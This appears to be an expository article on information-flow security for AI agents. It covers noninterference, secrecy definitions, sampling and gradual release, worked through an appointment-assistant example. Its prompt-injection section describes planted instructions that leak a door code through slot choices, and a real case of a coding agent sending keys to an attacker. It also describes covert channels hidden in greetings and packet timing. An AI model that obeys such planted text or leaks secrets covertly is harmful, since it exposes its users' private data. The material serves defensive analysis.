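# What an observer can learn from an AI agent that holds secrets

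## What it means to come to know an agent's secret

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to work on a task. It reads mail, looks things up, books appointments and sends messages on someone's behalf. To do this, it often needs confidential material, such as passwords, health records or a client's private instructions, and it often writes to people who should not learn it.

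Information-flow security is the branch of computer science that studies what outsiders can learn from a system's behaviour. Much of the early work concerned military computers shared by people with different clearances. Under the field's definitions, a system keeps a secret if an outsider who watches it, and reasons from what they see, learns nothing about the secret.

### The agent loop and what shows from outside

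*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The program that calls the model first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces a response: standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and any secrets. If the model's response contains a tool call, such as a request to look up Tuesday in the calendar, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message without a tool call.

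Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, write such a history as a list of alternating prompts and responses, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ. Each response is a random draw from a distribution that depends on everything earlier in the list. A secret that enters the context at the first step can therefore influence every later step, and the same context can yield different responses.

An observer is anyone who sees some of the agent's behaviour and reasons from it about the agent's secrets. The observer's view is everything they see of a run, including message text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) lists several other places where an agent can leak, including the database queries it writes, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and the notes it keeps in memory. An agent's operator therefore can't rely on filtering the final answer, as the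 operator of a plain chatbot could. An observer can also see refusals, some tool calls (a calendar invitation arrives, a taxi firm receives a booking) and the order of those calls.

An observer can learn a good deal about an agent's conversations without reading them, because encryption hides the content of network traffic but not the size and timing of the packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that used only those two features of a streamed reply to judge whether a conversation concerned a chosen sensitive topic. For most of the models tested, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure where a perfect classifier gets 100%. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 exchanges between users and models and 2,838 runs of systems in which several agents work together. An eavesdropper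 on the local network could use packet data alone to infer which model was answering, what category of prompt the user had sent and which task the agents were carrying out. What an observer can learn therefore depends partly on their position, since a correspondent sees the messages themselves while someone on the same network may see only packet data.

### An appointment assistant

Suppose an assistant manages appointments for one client. Its context holds the client's calendar, the medical reason for a clinic visit on Tuesday at ten, and the two-digit code that opens the street door of the client's building. The client has told it to keep the reason and the code from strangers, but strangers write to it all day, including a colleague who wants a meeting, a courier with a parcel, and a taxi firm. The assistant can read mail, send replies, accept or decline invitations, and book taxis.

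None of these people can open the client's medical notes. The access control rules, which set who may read which file, work as intended: the colleague has no permission to read the notes and never does. But the assistant has permission, because it needs the notes to plan the day, and it also writes to the colleague. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general. A sandbox determines whether an agent can access some information, and a separate kind of control has to govern where the information goes afterwards.

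Rushby (1992) made an earlier version of this complaint in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objecting that access-control definitions describe a mechanism and so give no guidance where the mechanism proves inadequate. One can also build a system that follows the access rules exactly and is still plainly insecure.

### Knowledge as what remains possible

A definition that covers inference needs an account of knowledge, and the usual one comes from logic. *Specifying Confidentiality* (Pucella, 2004) introduces it with an example in which a witness sees Alice kill Bob in the library but does not notice the weapon, which was a poker. As far as the witness can tell, it might have been a brick, so there are two possible worlds, one with a poker and one with a brick. The witness knows that Alice is the murderer, because that is true in both worlds, but does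 not know that the weapon was a poker, because that is true in only one. In general, a person knows a fact when it is true in every world they still consider possible. If K is the set of those worlds and S is the set of worlds in which the fact is true, the person knows the fact exactly when K is a subset of S. According to Pucella, the many definitions of confidentiality share the core idea that the adversary does not know anything about the protected data.

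In the assistant example, suppose the colleague has heard that the client is going to a clinic and can think of three reasons: physiotherapy for a knee, a blood test that requires fasting, or a gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) under sedation. These three reasons form the colleague's knowledge set, which contains the secret values still compatible with the colleague's view, and the colleague knows more when this set is smaller.

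The colleague proposes breakfast at eight on Tuesday. The assistant replies that the client can't eat before the appointment but could do a late lunch. Physiotherapy doesn't require fasting, so the colleague can rule it out, which leaves the blood test and the gastroscopy. If the colleague then suggests a restaurant out of town and hears that the client can't drive that day, they can rule out the blood test too. They now know the reason as surely as if they had read the notes. Neither reply names a procedure, so a filter that searched outgoing mail for "gastroscopy" would have let both through.

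The colleague reached this conclusion by comparing the reply with those the assistant would have sent in the other worlds. If the assistant had turned down every breakfast before every clinic visit in exactly those words, the colleague would have learned nothing about the reason from the reply. Whether a transcript is secure therefore depends on the transcripts that other secrets would have produced. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale, 2023) builds this comparison into its formal model. A function maps each run of a program to an observer's view of it, and the observer cannot tell two runs apart if their views are equal. The knowledge set is the set of secrets that occur in the runs sharing the observer's actual view.

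When an agent's behaviour involves chance, a knowledge set is too coarse to describe everything an observer learns. Suppose the colleague starts out thinking the three reasons are equally likely. These probabilities, held before seeing the view, are the observer's prior. Suppose also that the assistant writes the sentence about not eating with probability 0.9 when the client has to fast and 0.1 when the client does not, because the model sometimes misreads the notes. After a reply containing that sentence, physiotherapy has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5%, and each of the other reasons has about 47%. These updated probabilities are the posterior. The knowledge set has not changed, because all three reasons are still possible, but the colleague has learned that physiotherapy is unlikely. Pucella points out that a definition based only on possible worlds misses the case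 where every secret remains possible but one has become overwhelmingly likely.

### Noninterference

The best-known definition of a system that leaks no information is based only on what users do and what they see, not on knowledge or probability. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called one group of users noninterfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see.

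Their model is a machine that receives a sequence w of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Write see(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has processed w, and purge(w) for the same sequence with every command from the secret-holding group deleted. The group does not interfere with u if, for every possible sequence w,

see(w, u) = see(purge(w), u).

A finer version deletes only certain commands, which for the assistant would be those the client uses to enter the medical reason and the door code. One runs a week of correspondence twice, with and without those entries, and the colleague's mailbox must come out identical. Rushby describes this as an experiment in which the observer does something, looks at the result, and tries to tell whether the history was full or purged.

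Later work mostly changes the secret instead of deleting it. The classical property, as Soloviev and colleagues state it, is that any two executions that start from equal public inputs must yield equal public outputs. If every possible secret leads to the view the observer actually has, the observer can rule none of them out, so the knowledge set never shrinks. Joseph Halpern and Kevin O'Neill worked this idea out for systems of many agents. The breakfast reply violates the classical property because replacing the gastroscopy with physiotherapy changes the reply.

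The guarantee covers only what users can observe in the formal model. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function captured everything the system shows its users, and they set aside anything users learn by other routes. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, assume that users do not see when events happen, so a program can satisfy their definition and still leak secrets through its timing. They note that one could add clock ticks to what users observe. Given the traffic studies, anyone who applies the definition to a hosted language model should probably add them.

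Sampling is a deeper difficulty. An assistant that randomly opens some mails with "Hello" and others with "Hi" produces different outputs from the same secret. Strict equality would count this as a leak, although the greeting has nothing to do with the client's health. Requiring only that every view possible under one secret be possible under every other would fix this, but it is far too weak, as a small program from O'Neill and colleagues shows. The program reads a secret number. If the number is even, it outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01; if the number is odd, it swaps the probabilities. Both outputs are possible in either case, so the program meets the weaker requirement. Yet an observer who initially thinks even and odd equally likely can be 99% sure that the number is even after seeing a 0. If an assistant's choice of greeting depended on the door code in this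 way, a single mail would give away whether the code is even.

The condition therefore has to concern probabilities. Gray (1992) gave a definition of this kind based on Goguen and Meseguer's, and O'Neill and colleagues wrote one for interactive programs: each view must have the same probability whatever the secret. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a secret s after a view v is

P(s | v) = P(v | s) P(s) / Σ P(v | s′) P(s′),

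where the sum runs over all possible secrets s′. If P(v | s) is the same for every secret, it cancels and leaves P(s), the prior. The observer's beliefs stay exactly where they were, whatever they were to begin with. Garby and colleagues adopt probabilistic noninterference for agents on the plain ground that language models are stochastic.

Exact equality is a strict requirement for a language model, so *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the property for a tool-using agent with a tolerance δ. For every context and every pair of secrets, replacing one secret with the other must change the distribution of everything that leaves the agent by a distance of at most δ. If we measure this distance by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), an observer who has to choose between two equally likely secrets is right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2. The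 even-or-odd program has δ = 0.98, which gives the 99% found above. Differential privacy, a related guarantee, bounds the ratio of the output probabilities for inputs that differ only slightly.

The comparison in *PACE* covers raw bytes, so a door code that leaves the agent in an encoded or paraphrased form counts like any other difference. Testing alone cannot confirm the property, because a finite set of transcripts can be used to estimate the two distributions but not to prove that they are close, and the property also covers contexts that no tester has tried. Li and colleagues use the property as a standard and do not claim that their own system meets it.

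### Explicit and implicit flows

Secrets get into an observer's view in two ways. In an explicit flow, secret data appears in an output, as when a courier asks how to get in and the assistant writes that the door code is 47. In an implicit flow, the output contains nothing secret, but the agent's choice of action reveals secret information. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a bank account and follows the rule "if the balance is above a threshold, send this email". The email's text is fixed, but its arrival shows that the balance is above the threshold. If no email arrives, the recipient can conclude that the balance is not above it.

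The assistant does much the same when it books a taxi home from the clinic only for clients who have had sedation. The booking lists an address and a time, like any other. A dispatcher who knows about this habit can infer from a booking that a client was sedated, and from a day without bookings that no client was.

In an ordinary program, one can at least point to the line where the branch happens. A language model has no such line, because it computes each word of its response from the whole context, any part of which may affect that word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists disentangling information from different sources inside a model as an open research problem.

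### Why a useful assistant has to release something

Full noninterference for the medical reason would require the assistant to answer the breakfast invitation the same way whatever the reason was. It could do this by declining every breakfast before a clinic visit, which is workable, though a physiotherapy patient would miss some breakfasts unnecessarily. Full noninterference is not workable for the door code if a nurse is due for a home visit and the client wants her let in. She needs the actual code, and a reply that would be equally likely under all hundred codes would be useless to her.

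Release, or declassification, is the deliberate, permitted disclosure of something that depends on a secret. In Pucella's example of a password check, someone who tries a wrong password learns that the password is something else, and no login screen can prevent that. In the street door example, a stranger who tries 12 and fails has cut the knowledge set from a hundred codes to ninety-nine. Goguen and Meseguer already intended their policies to cover controlled downgrading of classified information, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents by checking their outputs against an explicit allowance for what may leak.

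Deciding what belongs in the allowance is harder. Lahjouji and Colaco point to contextual integrity, a theory on which whether a disclosure is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it and which norms hold between them. The assistant may give the code to the nurse but not to the colleague, although both are strangers to it. Lahjouji and Colaco also stress that every redaction reduces usefulness. Permitted facts can also reveal more together than they do separately. The client might be happy for a colleague to hear about the fasting or the driving, without having noticed that the two together identify the procedure. Goguen and Meseguer said explicitly that their approach does not deal with the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information. Later rules for permitted release, such as gradual release, constrain when an observer's knowledge may grow.

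### Passive and active observers

The colleague in the breakfast example is a passive observer, who only reads or asks ordinary questions. An active observer also plants instructions, usually through prompt injection, which means putting text in data the agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. The application can mark which part is which, but *AgentSecBench* notes that the model still computes its next word from both.

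Suppose a delivery notice ends with small print telling the assistant to accept the ten o'clock slot if the door code is 50 or higher, and the eleven o'clock slot otherwise. If the assistant complies, the sender receives an ordinary acceptance that halves the knowledge set. Seven such notices can single out one code among a hundred, even though no message states a digit of it.

Attacks on real products have been cruder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which an instruction hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and send them to an attacker's server inside a network look-up. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted the one the attacker used.

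An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. Tool documentation is useless unless it changes what the agent does, and if a clinic's form has a field for a preferred time, the agent should fill it in. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, whether text is an injection or a legitimate adjustment depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task.

The definitions must be much stricter to cover an active observer. An assistant might never let the door code affect its ordinary correspondence, so that a passive observer learns nothing about the code however long they watch. But the same assistant might reveal the code to the first stranger who plants the right sentence in its context. The condition in *PACE* therefore covers every context, including those that an attacker has partly written.

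## Halpern and O'Neill's definition of secrecy

To prove anything about the colleague's knowledge set, we need a description of everything the assistant might do and a rule for when two situations look the same to the colleague. Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* provides both and uses them to define secrecy. An agent in their framework is anything that holds information, so the assistant, the colleague and the taxi dispatcher are all agents.

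### Runs, points and information sets

At every moment, each agent has a local state containing all the information it has access to. The colleague's local state holds their mailbox, whatever they have heard about the client, and the time on their clock. The assistant's local state is its context. A global state consists of every agent's local state and the state of the environment, which includes anything else relevant.

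A run r is one complete history, a function that gives the global state at each time m = 0, 1, 2, .... For example, in one run the client is due a gastroscopy, the door code is 47 and the model samples a particular series of replies. Another run is identical except that one mail opens with "Hi" instead of "Hello". A system is the set of all runs that can happen. A point (r, m) is the run r at time m, and rᵢ(m) is the local state of agent i at that point.

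The information set of agent i at (r, m) contains every point that i cannot tell apart from the actual one:

Kᵢ(r, m) = { (r′, m′) : r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m) }.

Reading off the medical reason at each point in the colleague's information set gives the colleague's knowledge set.

### Total secrecy and f-secrecy

Let i be the observer and j the agent that holds the secret. Agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to i if, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′),

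Kᵢ(r, m) ∩ Kⱼ(r′, m′) ≠ ∅.

Total secrecy requires every local state the observer can be in to be compatible with every local state the secret-holder can be in. The assistant fails this test for a reason unrelated to anyone's health. Its context includes its mail, so a colleague who has just proposed breakfast can rule out every context without that proposal. Halpern and O'Neill concede that total secrecy is too strong for almost any imaginable system.

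They therefore let the designer choose which part of the state to protect. An information function f picks out a feature of j's local state, such as the medical reason. Agent j maintains total f-secrecy if, at every point (r, m) and for every value v that f can take, Kᵢ(r, m) contains a point where f equals v. The assistant may now read and answer the colleague's mail as long as all three medical reasons remain possible after every reply. The reply about not eating breaks the condition because it leaves no point in the colleague's information set where the reason is physiotherapy.

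The choice of f matters because an assistant can keep each of two secrets separately and still reveal how they are related. Suppose the assistant writes "Hello" if either the door code is even or the client will have sedation, but not both, and "Hi" otherwise. After a "Hello", every code and every medical reason is still possible, so the assistant has kept each secret separately. But an even code can no longer occur together with a gastroscopy, for which the client would be sedated, and a courier who knows the code can now tell whether the client will have sedation. To prevent this, the designer has to have f return the code and the medical reason together.

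Observers can also pool what they see. Balliu's *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis of Distributed Programs* gives an example that can be adapted to the assistant. Suppose the assistant always writes the same words to the colleague and to the taxi firm. It normally writes to the colleague first, but before a sedation it uses either order. Neither recipient can learn about the sedation alone. If they compare when their messages arrived and find that the taxi firm's came first, they can infer that there is a sedation.

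Total f-secrecy is a special case of nondeducibility, which Sutherland defined in 1986. Sutherland's model is a set of worlds and two functions, g and h, defined on that set. No information flows between g and h if, for any worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ with g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′). This condition is total f-secrecy when the worlds are points, g is the observer's local state and h is the protected feature. Nondeducibility is symmetric in g and h, which seems to imply that hiding the assistant's secrets from the colleague also means hiding the colleague's mail from the assistant. Halpern and O'Neill's version doesn't have this consequence, because f covers only the medical reason and the rest of the assistant's state can depend on the colleague to any extent.

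A different f is needed when the observer is active. Wittbold and Johnson described a system that combines each bit a user enters with a random bit and shows an outsider only whether the two differ. Any output is consistent with any input, so the inputs are secret. But the user sees each random bit in advance and can choose an input that cancels it, and so can send the outsider any message without error. An assistant that has obeyed a planted instruction could do the same. The remedy is to include the agent's strategy in its local state and let f return that strategy. Secrecy then requires that the outsider cannot tell which message the agent is trying to send.

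### Secrets that change with time

Total secrecy also fails because a colleague with a clock can rule out every context that belongs to another day. F-secrecy still holds for the medical reason and the door code, since they stay the same all week. It fails for a secret such as whether the client is at the clinic now, because a colleague who sees that it is three in the morning knows the client is not there.

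Halpern and O'Neill offer two ways to allow for this. The first, run-based secrecy, requires only that, for each state of the secret-holder, the observer thinks it possible that the state occurs at some time in the current run, past or future. The second uses an allowability function C, where C(r, m) is a set of points and the observer may rule out any point outside it. The secrecy condition applies only to points (r′, m′) in C(r, m). If C(r, m) contains all points with the same time m, the result is synchronous secrecy, which lets the colleague use only the clock. For an observer who knows the time only to within some tolerance, C(r, m) contains the points within that tolerance of m.

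### The same definition as a statement about knowledge

In the logic of knowledge, agent i knows a fact φ, written Kᵢφ, when φ is true throughout i's information set. A fact is j-local if its truth depends only on j's local state. Halpern and O'Neill prove that j maintains total secrecy with respect to i exactly when the only j-local facts that i ever knows are those true at every point of the system.

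Pucella states the version for f-secrecy, and the proof is short. Suppose every value of f is still possible for the colleague, and some fact about the value is false when the value is v. The colleague's information set contains a point with value v, where the fact is false, so the colleague does not know the fact. Conversely, if the information set contains no point with value v, the colleague knows that the value is not v, which is a fact about f.

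A designer who protects the medical reason with this definition does not have to list the hints that might reveal it. The definition already covers facts such as "the client must fast" and "the client can't drive on Tuesday" if the reason determines whether they are true.

For deliberate release, Halpern and O'Neill suggest deleting the released facts from the list of facts the observer must not know. In this logic, anyone who knows two facts also knows everything that follows from them, so a client who deletes both the fasting and the driving cannot consistently keep "it is a gastroscopy" on the list. The client can at least use the logic to find this conflict before the assistant sends any mail.

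Some later logics start from single facts instead. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, 2026) adds an operator for "φ is a secret of agent a". It holds when a knows φ, the model marks φ as secret in a's current local state, and no other agent can tell whether φ is true. The client could mark the gastroscopy as secret and leave the fasting unmarked, which is probably closer to how people think about privacy. The condition on other agents fits less well. The doctor also knows about the gastroscopy, so it could not be a secret in any model that includes the doctor.

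### Probabilistic secrecy and Shannon

All the definitions so far are possibilistic, meaning that they only ask what the observer can rule out, so they would also pass the even-or-odd program. Halpern and O'Neill's own example involves a cosmic ray. Bob types one of n equally likely words and the computer shows it to Alice, except that with probability ε a cosmic ray strikes and Alice sees a random word instead. Whatever Alice sees, Bob may have typed anything, so synchronous secrecy holds. Yet when Alice sees the word x, her probability that Bob typed x rises from 1/n to

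1 − ε(n − 1)/n,

which is almost 1 if ε is small.

Probabilistic synchronous secrecy rules this out. At any given time, the probability that the observer assigns to each state of the secret-holder must be the same whatever the observer has seen. If all agents' probabilities come from a common prior, this means that the secret-holder's state and the observer's state are independent. For a protected feature f, the condition becomes

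P(f = v | the observer's local state) = P(f = v) for every value v.

Shannon used the same condition in 1949 to define perfect secrecy for ciphers, where reading the encrypted message must leave the probability of every possible plaintext unchanged. The assistant's reply about not eating fails this condition because it makes physiotherapy less likely.

The equation needs a prior for the secret, and nobody may know how common gastroscopies are among the assistant's clients. Halpern and O'Neill avoid this problem by treating the secret as an initial choice without a probability and assigning probabilities only to what happens afterwards. They give the example of a coin that is either fair or double-headed. A thousand heads in a row are strong evidence that it is double-headed, even if we have no idea how common such coins are. The observer gets no evidence about the choice if each sequence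 of observations has the same probability whichever choice was made. This condition amounts to probabilistic noninterference. Halpern and O'Neill also mention a weaker condition, which limits how much information flows instead of forbidding any flow. Later work measures this flow in bits.

### Why sampled text makes possibilistic secrecy trivial

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a text x₁ … x_T in a context c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

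P(x₁ … x_T | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(x_T | c, x₁ … x_{T−1}).

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why these factors are practically never zero. Training penalises a model by −log P for each word that occurs, where P is the probability the model gave that word. This penalty grows without limit as P approaches zero, so the model learns to give every word at least a little probability.

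If every factor is positive, so is the product. Any finite reply that the assistant can write when the code is 47 then also has some tiny probability when the code is 12. So for every reply the colleague might receive and every possible code, there is a run in which the assistant has that code and sends that reply. The colleague can never rule out a code, so total f-secrecy holds.

Possibilistic secrecy holds even for an assistant instructed to put the door code at the top of every mail. Suppose this assistant writes the true code with probability 0.999 and otherwise writes one of the other ninety-nine codes at random. A stranger who starts with no idea of the code and reads "47" can be 99.9% sure of it. The assistant has still kept the secret perfectly in the possibilistic sense, so this definition is of no use for sampled text.

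The argument covers only what the model samples. If an ordinary program copies the door code into a taxi booking, a booking with 47 cannot occur when the code is 12. The argument also fails if any probability in the product is zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives a small model in which neither an a nor the end of the text can follow the letter b, so every finite text containing a b has probability zero.

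Most deployed systems create such zeros on purpose, because very unlikely words tend to spoil a text. Truncated sampling keeps an allowed set of tokens at each step, gives all others probability zero and rescales the rest. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, list the common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
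- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps tokens that are at least some fixed fraction as likely as the likeliest one.
- ε-sampling keeps tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

The allowed set depends on the context, and therefore on the secret. Suppose the choice between mentioning and not mentioning food comes down to one token, and the assistant mentions it with probability 0.9 if the client has to fast and 0.1 if not. With top-p at 0.95, both tokens stay in the allowed set, and a colleague who reads about not eating can't rule anything out. With top-p at 0.9, only the likelier token stays. The assistant can then no longer mention food if the client is a physiotherapy patient, so a colleague who reads the same sentence can rule out physiotherapy. The probability of physiotherapy falls only from 5% to zero,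 but in terms of possibility, a perfectly kept secret has been broken.

Truncation thus makes the possibilistic definition non-trivial, but probably far too strict. A reply is impossible under another secret if even one of its tokens falls outside the allowed set under that secret, and a long email has hundreds of tokens. Li and colleagues also note that only a few tokens survive truncation at each step in modern models, because their output distributions are often sharply peaked. In the extreme case, the model always chooses the most likely token and behaves like an ordinary deterministic program.

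To handle the cosmic ray, Halpern and O'Neill suggest a middle course with three degrees of likelihood: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and likely. Under this definition, the assistant that announces the door code would fail to keep it secret. The degrees would have to describe how likely each secret is after the observer has read the mail, because any particular long mail is very unlikely whatever the secret is.

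### Perfect recall and a known system

An observer has perfect recall if their local state always encodes the sequence of local states they have been through. Halpern and O'Neill prove that synchronous and run-based secrecy coincide when agents know the time and both sides have perfect recall. Without perfect recall, an observer could learn on Monday what the secret-holder's state will be on Tuesday and forget it overnight, without ever violating synchronous secrecy. They conclude that one should prove secrecy for observers who remember, since we can't rely on people to forget on demand. Perfect recall is close to realistic for an observer who keeps their messages in a mailbox.

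Synchronous secrecy may also fail to protect a secret that its holder has forgotten. Suppose the assistant's operator deletes the medical notes from its context on Wednesday, and the colleague works out the reason on Thursday from Tuesday's mails. The colleague has learned nothing about the assistant's current state, so synchronous secrecy can still hold, but the client would surely object. For agents whose operators clear or summarise their contexts, f should therefore return the secret's value over the whole run.

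The observer also knows the system, because information sets range over exactly the runs that can happen. Balliu says the attacker in this kind of work usually knows the complete program code. For the assistant, that would include the model's weights, its standing instructions and its sampling settings. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but a stranger writing to a hosted assistant normally has to guess all three.

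In the possibilistic case, the assumption is conservative. If the colleague is unsure which of two assistants is answering, their information set only gets larger, so a secret that both assistants keep stays safe. This doesn't hold for probabilities. Suppose a heart clinic gives its patients a very formal assistant and a sports clinic gives its patients a chatty one. Neither assistant's emails depend on the particular patient's condition, yet a stranger can tell from the tone which clinic the patient probably attends.

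### Observers who can only compute so much

The assumption of unlimited reasoning is harder to defend. An agent in this framework knows every logical consequence of its information, however long it would take to work out. Suppose the assistant encrypts the medical notes with the clinic's public key and the colleague intercepts the message. Only one set of notes fits the encrypted text, so the colleague's information set contains a single medical reason. This means f-secrecy fails, even though the colleague has no practical way to read the notes. Halpern and O'Neill admit that their definitions are unreasonable for most cryptographic systems.

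*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) gives the observer a knowledge algorithm to deal with this. The algorithm takes a fact φ and the observer's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or, if it lacks the resources to decide, "?". The observer algorithmically knows φ, written Xᵢφ, when the algorithm returns "Yes". The algorithm is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct about what the observer knows in the older sense, Kᵢφ. Secrecy then means that the observer can't compute the protected facts, even if they follow from what it has seen.

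What the adversary knows now depends on its algorithm. The standard choice in protocol analysis is the Dolev–Yao adversary, which can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it holds, but can't break the encryption. Halpern and Pucella show how much this adversary misses by describing a protocol they call Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends the bits of its key one after another. The Dolev–Yao adversary collects all the bits but never concludes that it has the key, while an adversary that knows the protocol does. Similarly, an observer that only searches emails for digits would never learn a door code that the assistant encoded in its choice of "Hello" or "Hi" in seven successive emails.

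An observer that is a language model will sometimes give wrong answers. Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005) treats a "Yes" from a randomised algorithm as evidence, which the observer must combine with a prior. Suppose a model reads the assistant's mails to judge whether each client will have sedation, and answers "Yes" for 90% of those who will and 10% of those who won't. If only one client in fifty will have sedation, a "Yes" raises the probability from 2% to about 16%, so the answer is still probably wrong.

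It is hard to say what a capable AI model can't compute. A list of permitted steps in the style of Dolev and Yao is inadequate because the model can infer a gastroscopy from "can't eat" and "can't drive" using general medical knowledge. Testing one model against the assistant's mails shows what one algorithm can find, but a newer model or a better prompt may find more. Cryptographers instead require secrecy against every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, roughly every algorithm that is feasible to run. Halpern and Pucella's framework allows for whole classes of adversaries like this. Pucella shows that if an encryption scheme meets the usual standard of this kind, the observer knows nothing about an encrypted message except perhaps its length. An AI model with a realistic amount of computing power belongs to this class, so its general cleverness doesn't help it with the encrypted notes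 as long as the scheme meets that standard.

Plain-language replies have no comparable protection. An observer with a copy of the assistant's model and a good idea of the rest of its context can insert each of the hundred possible door codes into that context, compute how likely the model was to write the mail the observer received, and apply Bayes' rule. That takes a hundred evaluations of the model. Halpern and Pucella describe a similar adversary, due to Lowe, who guesses a password and checks the guess offline against intercepted messages. If the observer is unsure about the rest of the context, it must average over many plausible contexts for each code, which takes more evaluations but is still ordinary computation.

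A sensible computational limit for such an observer would therefore be a budget, such as a number of model evaluations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this sort of limit to define a measure of information, which is the amount of structure that an observer with bounded computation can extract from data. The measure would need further work to serve as a definition of secrecy, because it doesn't cover what a message reveals about a secret. Any realistic budget is large enough to try every value of a two-digit door code.

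## Gradual release

The assistant must deliberately release some information to be useful, but the definitions so far do not specify when it may do so. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) proposed the rule that an observer's knowledge may grow only when the system deliberately releases something.

### The condition

Askarov and Sabelfeld work with a small programming language in which every variable is either public or secret. The observer knows the program and the initial public values, and sees each assignment to a public variable and the program finishing. These visible events are o₁, o₂, and so on. An assignment l := declassify(e) copies the value of the expression e into the public variable l and counts as a release event.

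After the first i events, the observer's knowledge set is

k(o₁ … oᵢ) = { s : the program can produce o₁ … oᵢ when its secrets are s },

where s gives the values of all secret variables together. If the program l := h₁ + h₂ outputs 10, the set contains (1, 9), (2, 8) and every other pair with that sum. Further events can remove secrets from the set but never add any. A program satisfies gradual release if, in every run and for every event oᵢ that is not a release,

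k(o₁ … oᵢ) = k(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁).

Before the first event, the set contains all secrets for which the program finishes. The condition therefore ignores anything an observer could learn from a program that hangs. If a program contains no declassify, the condition is equivalent to noninterference.

Suppose h can be 0, 1 or 2 and h₁ can be 0 or 1, which makes six combinations, and consider the program

l := declassify(h ≠ 0); if l then l₁ := declassify(h₁).

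If h is 2 and h₁ is 1, the observer learns from the first event that h is not 0, which leaves four possible combinations. The observer learns from the second that h₁ is 1, which leaves two. The end of the run rules out no more. The set of possible combinations shrank only at releases, so this run satisfies gradual release, and so do the others.

Now leave out the first release:

if h then l := declassify(h₁).

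If h is 0, this program finishes without assigning anything. The observer then sees only the end of the run, which narrows the six combinations to the two in which h is 0. Finishing is not a release, so the program violates the condition. The problem is that a secret determines whether a release takes place. Askarov and Sabelfeld give typing rules that prevent this by banning declassify inside any branch or loop that depends on a secret. A compiler can check these rules without running the program.

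### Free or busy

Suppose the client lets the assistant tell anyone whether a slot is free or busy, but not why it is busy. Each such answer is a release. The colleague asks about Tuesday at ten and considers four things possible: an empty slot, physiotherapy, a blood test and a gastroscopy. The assistant then sends three messages.

| Message | Release? | Still possible afterwards | Gradual release |
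|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday at ten is busy." | Yes | Physiotherapy, blood test, gastroscopy | Holds |
| "Would Wednesday suit you?" | No | Physiotherapy, blood test, gastroscopy | Holds |
| "The client can't eat before then." | No | Blood test, gastroscopy | Violated |

The second message passes only if the assistant would have suggested Wednesday whatever the reason was. If it would have offered a physiotherapy patient Tuesday afternoon instead, suggesting Wednesday would rule out physiotherapy.

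Excessive caution can also violate the condition. Suppose the assistant answers "busy" for physiotherapy and for a blood test, but writes "I can't discuss the calendar" when the appointment is a gastroscopy. The refusal is not a release, yet it leaves the gastroscopy as the only possibility. This is the same mistake as in the program that branches on h.

When a model samples its replies, the definition of gradual release would have to use the observer's probabilities instead of the knowledge set, as probabilistic secrecy does, and require them to stay constant between releases. The surest way to meet this requirement is probably to have an ordinary program look up the slot and pass only the word "busy" to the model that writes to the colleague. That model never receives the reason, so its choice of words can't reveal it.

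### How much a release reveals

Gradual release doesn't limit how much the observer learns at a release. The typing rule for declassify(e) doesn't depend on e, so an assistant that declassifies the client's entire medical notes can satisfy the condition just as one that declassifies "busy" does.

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what information the system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. Gradual release mainly concerns where, because it confines learning to marked points in the program. A policy that covers only one of these can leave a serious gap. In their example, a policy allows a shop to reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy limits what the shop may reveal but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and collect the whole number. The colleague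 has a similar opportunity, because they choose which slots to ask about.

A "what" policy divides the possible secrets into groups and requires that secrets in the same group look the same to the observer. If the policy releases only whether a slot is free or busy, one group contains the empty slot and the other contains the three medical reasons. Delimited release, by Sabelfeld and Myers, is a policy of this kind in which the programmer defines the groups by listing expressions. Two secrets belong to the same group if every listed expression has the same value for both.

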